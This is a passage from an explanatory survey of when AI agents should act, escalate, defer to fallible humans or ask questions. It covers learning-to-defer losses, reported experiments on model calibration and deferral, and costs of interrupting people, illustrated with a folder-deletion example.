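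A threshold on the highest probability can also miss unfamiliar cases, because a model may assign a high probability to the wrong class. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes these novel cases, which resemble little or nothing in the training data, from ambiguous ones, which could belong to more than one class.

### *Act or Escalate?*

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, examined whether language models behave as this kind of rule recommends. In their model, an agent predicts one of two outcomes, then either acts on the prediction or escalates the decision to a human. Escalating costs c_ℓ in labour, a wrong action costs c_w, and a correct action costs nothing. Their first theorem gives the best threshold for a calibrated agent as

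τ\* = 1 − c_ℓ/c_w

Under Chow's rule for two classes, if an error is four times as bad as a referral, the agent should act when it is at least 75% sure.

Their second theorem concerns miscalibration. If an agent overstates its probability of being right by a constant μ, it behaves as if its threshold were τ\* − μ, and its expected loss rises as μ moves away from zero in either direction. In the folder example, an agent that overstates its confidence by 0.05 has an effective threshold of 0.93 instead of 0.98. It may delete a folder that is 94% likely to be disposable, at an expected loss of 6, when a referral would have lost 2. An agent that understates its confidence by 0.05 never reaches 0.98, so it refers every folder and loses 2 each time. At high stakes, overconfidence therefore usually leads to greater losses than underconfidence. Neither adds any loss if no cases fall between the correct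 threshold and the effective one.

The experiments covered eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The four main datasets recorded whether guests kept or cancelled hotel bookings, whether a lender approved loan applications, whether people judged Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each prompt included an accuracy signal, such as that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 were approved. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act or escalate.

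DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to each model's escalation rates to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column below gives the cost ratio for which that threshold would be best.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
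| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. Model size did not predict caution. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than GPT-5-nano. These prompts did not mention costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself, but they show how differently the models behave without that information.

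To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the signal, measured how often the model escalated, and found the stated accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with a self-estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments. The method assumes that removing the signal changes a model's estimate of its accuracy but not its threshold for escalating.

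The researchers then tried to move two models towards the best policy for a cost ratio of 4. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched that policy.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| Cost ratio stated | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| More reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| Both | 78.8 | 87.1 |

Stating the costs helped Qwen little unless it could also reason at length, whereas GPT-5-mini improved with either change. The scores in the first and third rows are hard to interpret because the researchers did not give the models the cost ratio used to score them.

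Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was greater than 1. The model then scored between 98.3% and 100% on every dataset, including the film ratings, which they had left out of the training.

The model relied heavily on the signal. When the researchers removed it in tests on hotel bookings and loans, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, typically between 75% and 85%. The guess matters little at extreme cost ratios, because a wide range of accuracies leads to the same decision. But at a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, the score fell to between 48% and 68%. The training therefore taught the model to apply the rule to a given probability,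 but not to judge its own accuracy. An agent deleting folders would rarely be told its accuracy and would have to estimate it.

### The fixed cost of a referral

Chow's rule and the model in *Act or Escalate?* both give a referred case a fixed cost and assume that whoever receives it never makes a mistake. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops this assumption for a junior AI agent that can pass its work to a senior one. At the last step of a task, the junior agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below the senior agent's reliability minus c/L, where c is the cost of escalating and L is the loss from a wrong decision. If a folder's owner errs with probability e = 0.03, any wrong decision loses 100, and asking the owner costs 2, the threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.95.

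A fixed referral cost can still account for the owner's errors if the owner is equally likely to err on every folder. The expected loss from a referral is then 2 + 0.03 × 100 = 5, and setting c to 5 in Chow's rule gives the same threshold of 0.95. No single value of c works if the owner is reliable about recent folders but often wrong about old ones.

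## Deferring to people who make mistakes

If an owner is reliable about recent folders but often wrong about old ones, the agent needs to know how likely the owner is to be wrong about the folder in question. Write q(x) for the agent's probability of being wrong about case x, and e(x) for the person's. If any error loses L and a referral costs c, deciding alone has an expected loss of q(x)L and deferring has one of c + e(x)L. The agent should defer when

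e(x) + c/L < q(x)

This rule extends the junior agent's rule to error rates that vary from case to case. If the person never errs, it reduces to Chow's rule. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves the version with no query cost and notes that a cost is easy to add.

### Different strengths

Suppose an agent and a person handle two equally common kinds of case.

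| Who decides | First kind | Second kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 95% right | 75% right | 85% |
| Person | 80% right | 90% right | 85% |
| Agent on the first, person on the second | 95% right | 90% right | 92.5% |

The agent and the person each score 85% alone, but together they reach 92.5%. Researchers call it complementarity when a combination does better than either member. It requires that each be better at some cases and that the agent can recognize which cases those are. If the person were five points better than the agent at both kinds of case, the person should decide everything. In the table, the person's advantage on the second kind is 15 points, so deferring is worthwhile when c/L is below 0.15.

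An agent that considered only its own confidence would also defer on the second kind. But suppose the person is right about 98% of the first kind and 70% of the second. Deferring on the second kind, where the agent is least confident, then gives an overall accuracy of 82.5%, which is worse than never deferring. Deferring on the first kind, where the agent is most confident, gives 86.5%.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a program that detects melanoma but is poor at recognizing the non-pigmented form, so it passes those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing that form, the program should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. The paper named this approach "learning to defer" and showed that abstaining at a fixed penalty is the special case of this approach in which the person's loss is the same every time.

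### Training for the whole system's loss

An agent seldom knows q(x) or e(x), so a designer trains it on past cases. Each record contains the case x, the correct answer y and the person's decision m. The program has two parts, a classifier h that gives an answer and a rejector r that equals 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if it does not. With no query cost, the system loss is the share of cases in which whoever decides is wrong:

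P(r(x) = 0 and h(x) ≠ y) + P(r(x) = 1 and m ≠ y)

Minimizing this directly is hard for two reasons. First, standard training methods adjust a program's parameters in whichever direction reduces the loss, but a small adjustment usually changes no decisions, so the error count stays the same and doesn't show which direction is better. Second, the best classifier depends on which cases the rejector leaves to it, and the best rejector depends on which cases the classifier gets right.

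Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, prove that the difficulty is fundamental. In their setting, the classifier and the rejector each divide the cases with a flat boundary, such as a straight line through points on a page. Even if some such pair makes no errors, no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding a pair that does noticeably better than guessing, unless NP and RP, two classes of computational problem that most experts think are different, are the same. Without a person to defer to, an efficient algorithm can find an error-free flat boundary whenever one exists.

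Designers therefore minimize a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that leads to good decisions when it is small. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more label. The program gives every label a positive share, and the shares add up to 1. It then picks the option with the largest share. If p_y is the share of the correct label and p_d is the share of deferring, the loss on one record is

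−log p_y − [m = y] log p_d

where [m = y] is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. If the person was wrong, this is the standard loss for training a classifier. If the person was right, the program also gains by giving deferral a larger share.

At the minimum, each label's share is proportional to the probability that it is correct, and deferring's share is proportional to the probability that the person is right. These are the shares for the original two kinds of case, with two possible labels.

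| | Likelier label | Other label | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 0.95/1.8 = 0.53 | 0.05/1.8 = 0.03 | 0.80/1.8 = 0.44 |
| Second kind | 0.75/1.9 = 0.39 | 0.25/1.9 = 0.13 | 0.90/1.9 = 0.47 |

The largest share gives the right decision for both kinds.

### Consistency and realizable consistency

A surrogate is consistent (or Bayes-consistent) if minimizing it over every possible function also minimizes the system loss. Mozannar and Sontag proposed the first consistent surrogate for deferring with more than two labels. But a designer searches only a limited set of functions, such as those with flat boundaries or neural networks of a certain size, and consistency doesn't guarantee that minimizing the surrogate finds the best one in that set.

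Suppose the cases fall into two groups. The person is always right about the first group, where no straight line separates the labels, but a straight line does separate them in the second. A classifier limited to straight lines can avoid every error by deferring on the first group and fitting its line to the second. But Mozannar and Sontag's loss includes −log p_y for every case, so it still penalizes the classifier for getting the first group wrong. Training may then produce a compromise that fits neither group.

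Realizable consistency rules this out. It guarantees that minimizing the surrogate within the limited family finds a program with zero system loss if the family contains one. There is no guarantee otherwise, so neither kind of consistency implies the other.

Mozannar and colleagues designed a surrogate with the second property by putting both shares inside one logarithm:

−2 log(p_y + [m = y] p_d)

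On a record that the person got right, this loss is zero whether the program gives 0.9 to deferring and 0.1 to the correct label, or 0.5 to each. Mozannar and Sontag's loss (with natural logarithms) is 2.41 for the first split and 1.39 for the second, so it pushes the program to learn the label even when deferring would be enough.

In tests on artificial data, Mozannar and colleagues blended their loss with an ordinary classification loss and tuned the mixture. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system.

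| Surrogate | Guarantee | An error-free program exists | None exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Madras and colleagues | Realizable consistency | 99.2% | 77.4% |
| Mozannar and Sontag | Consistency | 89.1% | 82.8% |
| Mozannar and colleagues (blended) | Both, before blending | 97.9% | 87.9% |

Each of the first two surrogates did relatively well where its own guarantee would suggest. Mozannar and colleagues could not tell whether their surrogate was also consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that it is in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024). They also found surrogates that keep both guarantees when deferring has a more general cost, such as a charge for the person's time on top of any errors.

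### Several experts and two-stage training

If the agent can choose among several people, it should defer to the one with the lowest c + e(x)L, provided that this is below q(x)L. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, trained such a system by adding one "defer" label per expert. Their surrogate losses were consistent but not realizable-consistent, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) later developed ones that are both. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) derives guarantees for when cases arrive one at a time and the experts vary.

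The 2025 paper also covers two-stage training, in which the designer trains the classifier first, then keeps it fixed while training the part that decides who handles each case. This is convenient if the classifier already exists, but the classifier cannot then specialize in the cases that people find hard.

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, put limits on how much this can matter for a task with two labels. They measure the flexibility of a family of programs by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases the family can label in every possible way. With a dimension of 100 for the classifier and 10 for the rejector, and the best choice of families of those sizes, the worst-case increase in the error rate is between about 1 and 10 percentage points. Both limits shrink as the classifier becomes more flexible.

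Adding experts can also make training worse. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss, when extended to several experts, adds a term for every expert who was right. With ten experts, a record that all ten got right has eleven times the weight of one that all ten got wrong, so training concentrates on cases the experts can already handle. A later method rewards only the highest-scoring correct expert, but it can teach the program to ignore a specialist who rarely scores highest.

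Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, avoid both problems by estimating the probability of each label separately from the probability that each expert is right. In a test on photographs with simulated experts whose skills largely overlapped, the older surrogate's accuracy fell from 81.5% with 8 experts to 71.2% with 32. The new surrogate's accuracy stayed at about 92%, compared with 91% for a classifier that never deferred. In another test, when the classifier and the expert estimates used separate networks, average accuracy differed by less than 0.1 points between training them together and training them in two stages.

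### Experiments with human labels

Many experiments on deferral simulate the person. Others use real human labels, often from CIFAR-10H, which contains about fifty crowdworkers' labels for each of 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. Mozannar and Sontag represented an average worker by drawing one of these labels at random for each photograph. The drawn labels were correct 95.2% of the time overall, but accuracy varied by category, from 91.0% on cats to 97.8% on horses.

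They trained on half of these photographs, plus 50,000 others with no crowdworker labels, and tested on the rest. The table compares their method with one that trains a classifier separately, estimates the person's accuracy, and chooses whichever of the two seems more likely to be right.

| | System accuracy | Share decided by the classifier | Accuracy on that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag | 96.3% | 52% | 99.2% |
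| Comparing confidence | 95.1% | 79% | 96.1% |

With the first method, the system made about a fifth fewer errors than the person alone and left the person only half of the photographs. When the system compared confidence instead, it saved more work but was no more accurate than the person.

Montreuil and colleagues used the same photographs, each labeled by several crowdworkers. Their system was right 96.2% of the time, compared with 89% for the classifier alone. Five other learning-to-defer methods scored between 94.6% and 96.0%, so deferring at all mattered much more than the choice of surrogate loss.

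Learned deferral does not always beat a simple confidence threshold. Mozannar and colleagues tested nine tasks with human labels, including chest X-rays, hate speech and predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. A method that used only the classifier's confidence was more accurate than their new surrogate on five tasks, by at most one percentage point, and less accurate on the other four, by at most 1.4 points. The researchers recommend first trying the method that compares the classifier's confidence with the person's estimated accuracy. The large gains on artificial data came from problems in which the person's strengths followed a simple pattern, and real people's strengths may be harder to predict from the case.

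Even when deferral improves overall accuracy, the remaining errors can fall more heavily on one group. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on tweets, using simulated moderators, and measured how much more often the system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a moderator who was equally accurate on both groups. When the system compared confidence to decide who judged each tweet, the gap rose to 0.449, so the combined system was more biased than either the classifier or the moderator alone.

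### Asking a fallible owner

In all of these systems, the person's decision is final, whereas an agent that asks can overrule a doubtful reply.

Sometimes asking solves a problem that deferring cannot. Take the two teams whose folders the agent should merge only if their naming schemes match. Suppose the agent knows only the first team's scheme and a colleague knows only the second's. Either of them deciding alone would be right half the time, so deferring to the colleague doesn't help. If the agent asks the colleague which scheme the second team uses, it can always decide correctly. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) proves that deferral is suboptimal for some kinds of data. It trains models to decide when to request human feedback and to use that feedback as an extra input. These models do better than deferral when the feedback contains more information than a decision alone.

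For the folder on the shared drive, suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e whether or not anyone needs the folder. With q = 0.1, L = 100 and F = 5, an agent that follows the answer can lose in two ways:

- Nobody needs the folder, but the owner says that someone does. The agent keeps it, which adds 0.9 × e × 5 = 4.5e to the expected loss.
- Someone needs the folder, but the owner says that nobody does. The agent deletes it, which adds 0.1 × e × 100 = 10e.

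Following the answer has a total expected loss of 14.5e, compared with 4.5 for leaving the folder without asking, so the answer is worth 4.5 − 14.5e. If asking adds a loss of 2, it stops being worthwhile when e reaches 2.5/14.5, or about 0.17. At 4.5/14.5, or about 0.31, the answer becomes worthless even if asking adds no loss. Above that value of e, the agent's q stays above 0.048 even after the human answers "nobody needs it", so the agent should keep the folder anyway.

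| Owner's error rate e | Defer | Ask, then weigh the reply | Leave without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.4 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

Deferring and asking have the same expected loss until e reaches 0.31. Above that, an agent that defers accepts bad decisions, while an agent that asks incurs only the loss from the query.

Even a small error rate makes fewer questions worth asking. If the owner is wrong 5% of the time, the range of q where the agent should ask shrinks from 0.02–0.6 to 0.024–0.28. The upper limit moves more because, when someone probably needs the folder, asking risks a deletion that leaving it alone would avoid. Once the error rate e exceeds 0.29, asking is not worthwhile at any value of q.

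The kind of error matters as well as the rate. Suppose one owner calls 30% of needed folders disposable but makes no errors on disposable ones. Only a tenth of the folders are needed, so this owner is wrong 3% of the time, and following the answers gives an expected loss of 3. A more cautious owner recognizes every needed folder but says that 30% of the disposable ones are needed. That owner is wrong 27% of the time, but the expected loss is only 1.35. With the query cost of 2 included, the agent should ask the second owner but not the first.

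A system can use a learning-to-defer loss and still ignore human error. *PACT* (2026) uses such a loss to train a robot assistant to decide when to ask. The loss has one penalty for interrupting the person and another for acting wrongly without asking, but none for a mistaken reply, so it suits cases where the person is nearly always right.

### Errors that the agent and the person share

The folder calculation assumes that the owner's mistakes are independent of the evidence the agent already has, but people and programs often find the same cases hard. In Mozannar and Sontag's photograph experiment, the reported figures imply that the person was right on 93% of the photographs the system deferred, compared with 95.2% of all photographs.

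The more often the agent and the person are wrong in the same cases, the less they can gain from combining their judgments. In the earlier example's second kind of case, the agent is wrong 25% of the time and the person 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 2.5% of cases, so someone who always knew which of them to believe could be right 97.5% of the time. If the person errs only where the agent also errs, the limit is 90%, which the agent can reach by always deferring to the person.

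An agent that asks a human can also mistake an error they share for confirmation. Suppose the agent thinks the folder is probably disposable, partly because it is missing from a list of active projects. The owner is wrong about 20% of needed folders and 20% of unneeded ones. If the owner's mistakes were unrelated to the list, the reply "nobody needs it" would lower q, the probability that the folder is needed, from 0.1 to 0.027, and the agent should delete the folder.

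But suppose the owner checks the same list before replying, and wrongly approves deleting 60% of the needed folders missing from it. The reply then lowers q only to 0.077, so the agent should keep the folder. If the agent used the owner's overall error rate, it would delete the folder, with an expected loss of 7.7 instead of 4.6 for keeping it.

The relevant error rate is therefore the owner's rate on cases that look like this one to the agent. The rule for deferring uses that rate, e(x), so it accounts for shared errors if the estimate comes from similar cases. An average over all of the owner's decisions can badly understate the risk.

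Amin and colleagues measure what a second source adds by its marginal value, which is the value of both sources together minus the value of the first. It can be close to zero if the sources mostly repeat each other, even if the second source is valuable alone. It can also be higher than the second source's value alone, as with the two weak link searches.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) estimates the dependence between experts directly. The method uses one expert as a reference and learns every other option's error rate separately for cases where the reference is right and cases where it is wrong. In the paper's example, an option fails 10% of the time when the reference succeeds and 60% of the time when the reference fails. If the reference fails in a fifth of cases, the option's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2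 × 0.6 = 20%. The system also decides what extra information to give the expert it defers to, and acquires that information only if the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee.

### The shortage of data on human decisions

To estimate e(x), a designer needs cases that record both the person's decision and the correct answer. Large datasets usually contain only the correct answer. Charusaie and colleagues give the example of a system for diagnosing pneumonia that moves to a new hospital. It may have plenty of labelled X-rays but no information about the strengths and weaknesses of the radiologists there. The folder agent would need records of what each owner decided and whether anyone later missed the folder.

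One remedy is to fill in the missing human decisions with predictions. In the photograph experiment, Mozannar and Sontag trained a model on the 5,000 photographs with crowdworker labels to predict when the person would be wrong, then used its predictions for the other 50,000. The system's accuracy was 96.3%, only slightly higher than the 96.0% it reached by training on the large set first and then learning to defer from the small one.

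Two-stage training also helps when records of human decisions are scarce. The designer can train the classifier on all the data, because that stage needs no human decisions, and use the records only to learn when to defer. Charusaie and colleagues show that this can require fewer human decisions than joint training if the family of classifiers includes the best possible one.

They also propose active learning, in which the program chooses the most informative cases for the person to label. Their algorithm first looks for the boundary between the cases the person gets right and the ones they get wrong, then trains the classifier and rejector to fit it.

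Another approach is to learn from many people at once. Madras and colleagues argue that people tend to make similar mistakes, so they suggest pooling decisions from a crowd. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) lists several more recent methods, including meta-learning, which trains a system on many experts so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples. Pooling works less well for knowledge that only one person has. For example, an agent can learn little from other owners' records about whether a particular owner remembers what is in an old folder.

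## What a question costs in interruption and delay

The query cost, set at c = 2 in the folder example, has four parts: notifying the person, the time they take to answer, the time they need to get back into their own work, and the agent's wait. As a sum,

c = n + h + r + wT

where n is the loss from the notification, h the loss from answering, r the loss from recovering afterwards, and w the loss for each minute that the agent waits over a delay of T minutes. The owner bears n, h and r, while wT falls on whoever wants the task finished. If the agent can check other folders in the meantime, w may be close to zero.

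### Measured interruption costs

Answering a question may take only seconds. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people working alongside CowPilot, an agent that uses websites, spent an average of 24 seconds intervening in standard tasks and 14 seconds in tasks they chose themselves. These figures are for interventions rather than replies to questions, but a short reply should take about as long.

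People seem to take a long time to get back to work after an interruption. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer use of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. After switching to an email alert, people spent an average of nine and a half minutes on email and other programs before returning to any program they had left. They then took about 16 more minutes to settle back into their earlier work. For chat messages, the two averages were 8 minutes and 11 to 12 minutes. After 27% of alerts, people took more than two hours to resume work in the window they had been using. They returned sooner to windows that stayed visible, which suggests that an agent's question should not cover the person's work.

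These times are poor estimates of r, because people do other useful things before they return to a task and often break off without any alert. In *No Task Left Behind?*, Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005) shadowed 24 office workers for more than 700 hours. The workers resumed 77% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds. They worked on an average of 2.26 other pieces of work in between, so little of that time may have been wasted.

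Estimating r requires comparing the same work with and without interruptions. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, mostly students, to play a personnel manager answering three batches of 12 emails. During two batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them with a question about every two minutes.

| | No questions | Questions about personnel | Questions about other things |
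|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on emails, excluding interruptions | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People worked faster when the supervisor interrupted them, so r was negative when measured in minutes spent on the emails. They made no more errors, but they reported more stress, frustration and effort. The researchers suggest that people hurry to make up for the time they expect to lose. A session of about 20 minutes cannot show whether they could keep up that pace all day.

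Other experiments did find a delay. In Cardiff University research described in Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009), a five-second interruption slowed people down on the next step of a seven-step computer task. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) reports longer task times but no effect on stress, the reverse of the email experiment's results. No single value of r fits all this evidence, and a value in minutes can leave out much of the burden. A designer who cannot estimate r may prefer to cap the number of questions.

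Whether the agent should ask can still depend on r. Suppose the losses in the folder example are minutes. An answer about one folder is worth at most 4.76 minutes, so if each interruption delays the owner by ten minutes, the agent should never ask about a single folder. Asking about several at once may still be worthwhile. If one interruption takes ten minutes however many folders it covers, and each answer adds half a minute, then asking about m folders with q = 0.1 takes 10 + 0.5m minutes and saves 4.5m minutes, which is worthwhile for three or more folders.

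Better timing can also make a question less disruptive. Horvitz measured how long LookOut's users spent reading a message before they opened the calendar. The program used these measurements to time its offer of help, waiting longer when the message was longer.

### Waiting for a reply

Most replies come quickly, but a few take hours. In the coding-agent sessions analysed in *TraceLab* (2026), the median wait for the user's next message was 1.4 minutes, and a tenth of waits lasted more than 20.6 minutes. The website for SyFI's *TraceLab* project lists a 99th percentile of about 11 hours. These figures include waits after the agent had finished a job, so they may overstate how long people take to answer a question.

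Expected loss depends on the mean wait, which can be far longer than the median. If 99 replies take two minutes each and one takes 11 hours, the median is two minutes but the mean is about 8.6 minutes. An agent that estimates its wait from the median would ask too often.

A long wait does not always matter. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that organisations using agents most often set the maximum acceptable response time in minutes, and some run requests in hourly or overnight batches. Only 5 of the 20 systems it examined in detail had to respond in real time. One agent's w can therefore be many times another's.

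### Searching, asking or carrying on

An agent that lacks a fact can sometimes find it without asking anyone. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can search existing records, ask a person, or continue work that does not depend on the missing fact. In their running example, an agent is buying supplies for a manager who has not stated the longest acceptable delivery time. The agent may find this limit in earlier orders, and it can calculate what each supplier would charge before it knows the limit.

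In each period, the agent can either search once or do one unit of other work. The manager is available with probability a in each period and can then answer one question. While a question is pending, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the fact first. Every period before the task is complete adds a loss of w. Notifying the manager adds a loss of n, an answer adds h, and each search adds a loss of its own. The model has no separate term for recovery, so r has to be included in n or h. The manager takes an average of 1/a periods to become available, so an agent with nothing else to do loses an average of w/a while it waits.

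Let p be the probability that the records contain the fact, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

s(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

The numerator is the probability that the first k searches miss the fact and the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that the first k searches all fail, either because the records don't contain the fact or because every search missed it. Each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the fact.

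In the paper's illustration, p = 0.6, α = 0.5, a = 0.5, w = h = 1 and a search costs 0.1. If the agent has already asked and has no other work, a successful search avoids the cost of the manager's answer (1) and of an expected two-period wait (2). The last column multiplies this total saving of 3 by s(k).

| Failed searches | Chance that the records contain the fact | Chance that the next search succeeds | Expected saving from one more search |
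|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 43% | 21% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 27% | 14% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 16% | 8% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 9% | 4% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 4% | 2% | 0.07 |

When the manager is unavailable, the agent should search again if the expected saving is above 0.1. It should therefore stop after five failures.

The agent needs a different threshold for deciding when to ask, because a successful search before asking also avoids the notification cost, n. With the same numbers, the agent should ask at once if n = 1.5, after one failed search if n = 3, after three if n = 8, and after six if n = 60. With n = 1.5, it goes on searching while it waits for an answer. With n = 60, it searches more times before asking than it would with a question pending, because one success would still avoid the cost of 60.

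### Why other work can make an agent ask sooner

It might seem that an agent with plenty to do has less need to ask. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can be true. Suppose that one search is enough to settle whether the records contain the fact, that p = 0.5 and n = 1, and that the other values stay the same. These are the expected losses:

| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first |
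|---|---|---|
| No other work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent has no other work and searches first, it loses 1.1 for the search and the period it takes. Half the time the search fails, and the agent loses 4 more: 1 for the notification, 2 for the wait and 1 for the answer. The expected loss is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.1. Asking first is worse because the agent always incurs the loss from the notification.

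If one unit of work remains, searching delays it by one period, but the agent can do it while waiting for an answer. The agent should therefore ask immediately. If the manager is available, the agent works while the manager answers, and if not, it searches during that period. Asking first raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 0.5 to 0.75, but the expected loss is lower than if the agent searched first. With these costs, the remaining unit of work changes the best first move when p is between 0.42 and 0.525.

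Being able to withdraw a question has a similar effect. If the agent had to stop searching after asking, its best plan would be to search first, with a loss of 3.60. Because it can keep searching after it asks, it asks sooner and the loss falls to 3.55. A low ask rate is therefore poor evidence that an agent uses people's time well. When the researchers allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work increased the expected number of human answers under the best policy in at least 88% of the settings they examined.

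### Several agents and one person

When one person supervises several agents, each question can delay the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score based only on a question's own task, such as the task's urgency, always gives the optimal order for answering questions.

Their example has three tasks with no other work left and a person who is always available. Task A is urgent (w = 4), and a search has a 75% chance of finding its missing fact. Task B is less urgent (w = 1), and a search has a 10% chance. Task C is the least urgent (w = 0.5), and a search cannot help. A search costs 0.01, and a notification and an answer cost 0.05 each. The table gives the expected loss depending on which question the person answers first.

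| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

The person should answer A first when only A and B are waiting, but B first once C joins them, even though nothing about A or B has changed. With C waiting, answering A first would usually leave both B and C in the queue, because B's search seldom succeeds. If the person answers B first, A will probably find its own fact by searching in the meantime, and the person can then answer C. Scoring each one separately would rank A and B in the same order in both cases.

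The best decisions depend on the whole set of tasks, but the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore approximate the answer from problems small enough to solve exactly. Let V(i) be the lowest expected loss for task i if it had a person to itself, and V(i, j) the lowest expected loss for tasks i and j if they share one. The pairwise price of shared attention is

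price(i, j) = V(i, j) − V(i) − V(j)

When two agents share one person, sharing adds an extra loss. Suppose both agents can do nothing but wait for the person, with delay losses of 4 and 1 per period and a = 0.5. The person should answer the more urgent question first, so the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, and the extra loss is 2. The estimated loss for a larger group is the sum of all the V(i) plus the extra loss for every pair. In each period, the Pairwise Coordination Policy chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate loss and estimated future loss. The policy is optimal when no more than two tasks still lack their facts. If no search can succeed, its expected loss is at most twice the optimum.

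The researchers tested the policy on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, small enough to calculate the true optimum.

| Policy | Average excess over the optimum | Worst excess | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Same method without the pairwise prices | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236% | 18.2% |
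| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 331% | 30.6% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% | 28.7% |

Most of the improvement over the three simple rules comes from weighing search, work and questions properly for each task. The pairwise prices add little on average, but they prevent some bad results and matter more as the queue grows. In simulations, they saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. They also depend on a good estimate of the person's availability. When that estimate was 0.2 too low, the method without pairwise prices did better.

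Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents carry out purchasing tasks, with a script playing the manager. When searching was expensive and the manager was available in only a quarter of periods, the average loss was 40.3 under the pairwise policy and 46.6 under a policy of always asking. When searching was still expensive but the manager was always available, the two policies gave identical results. Each setting had only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely.

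In the model, the manager's answers and any facts found by searching are always correct. If the manager could misremember the delivery limit, asking would be less attractive, and the agent would have a reason to check the records even after a reply. The model also spreads the manager's availability evenly over time, whereas people often answer several questions together when they check in.

### Answers that arrive too late

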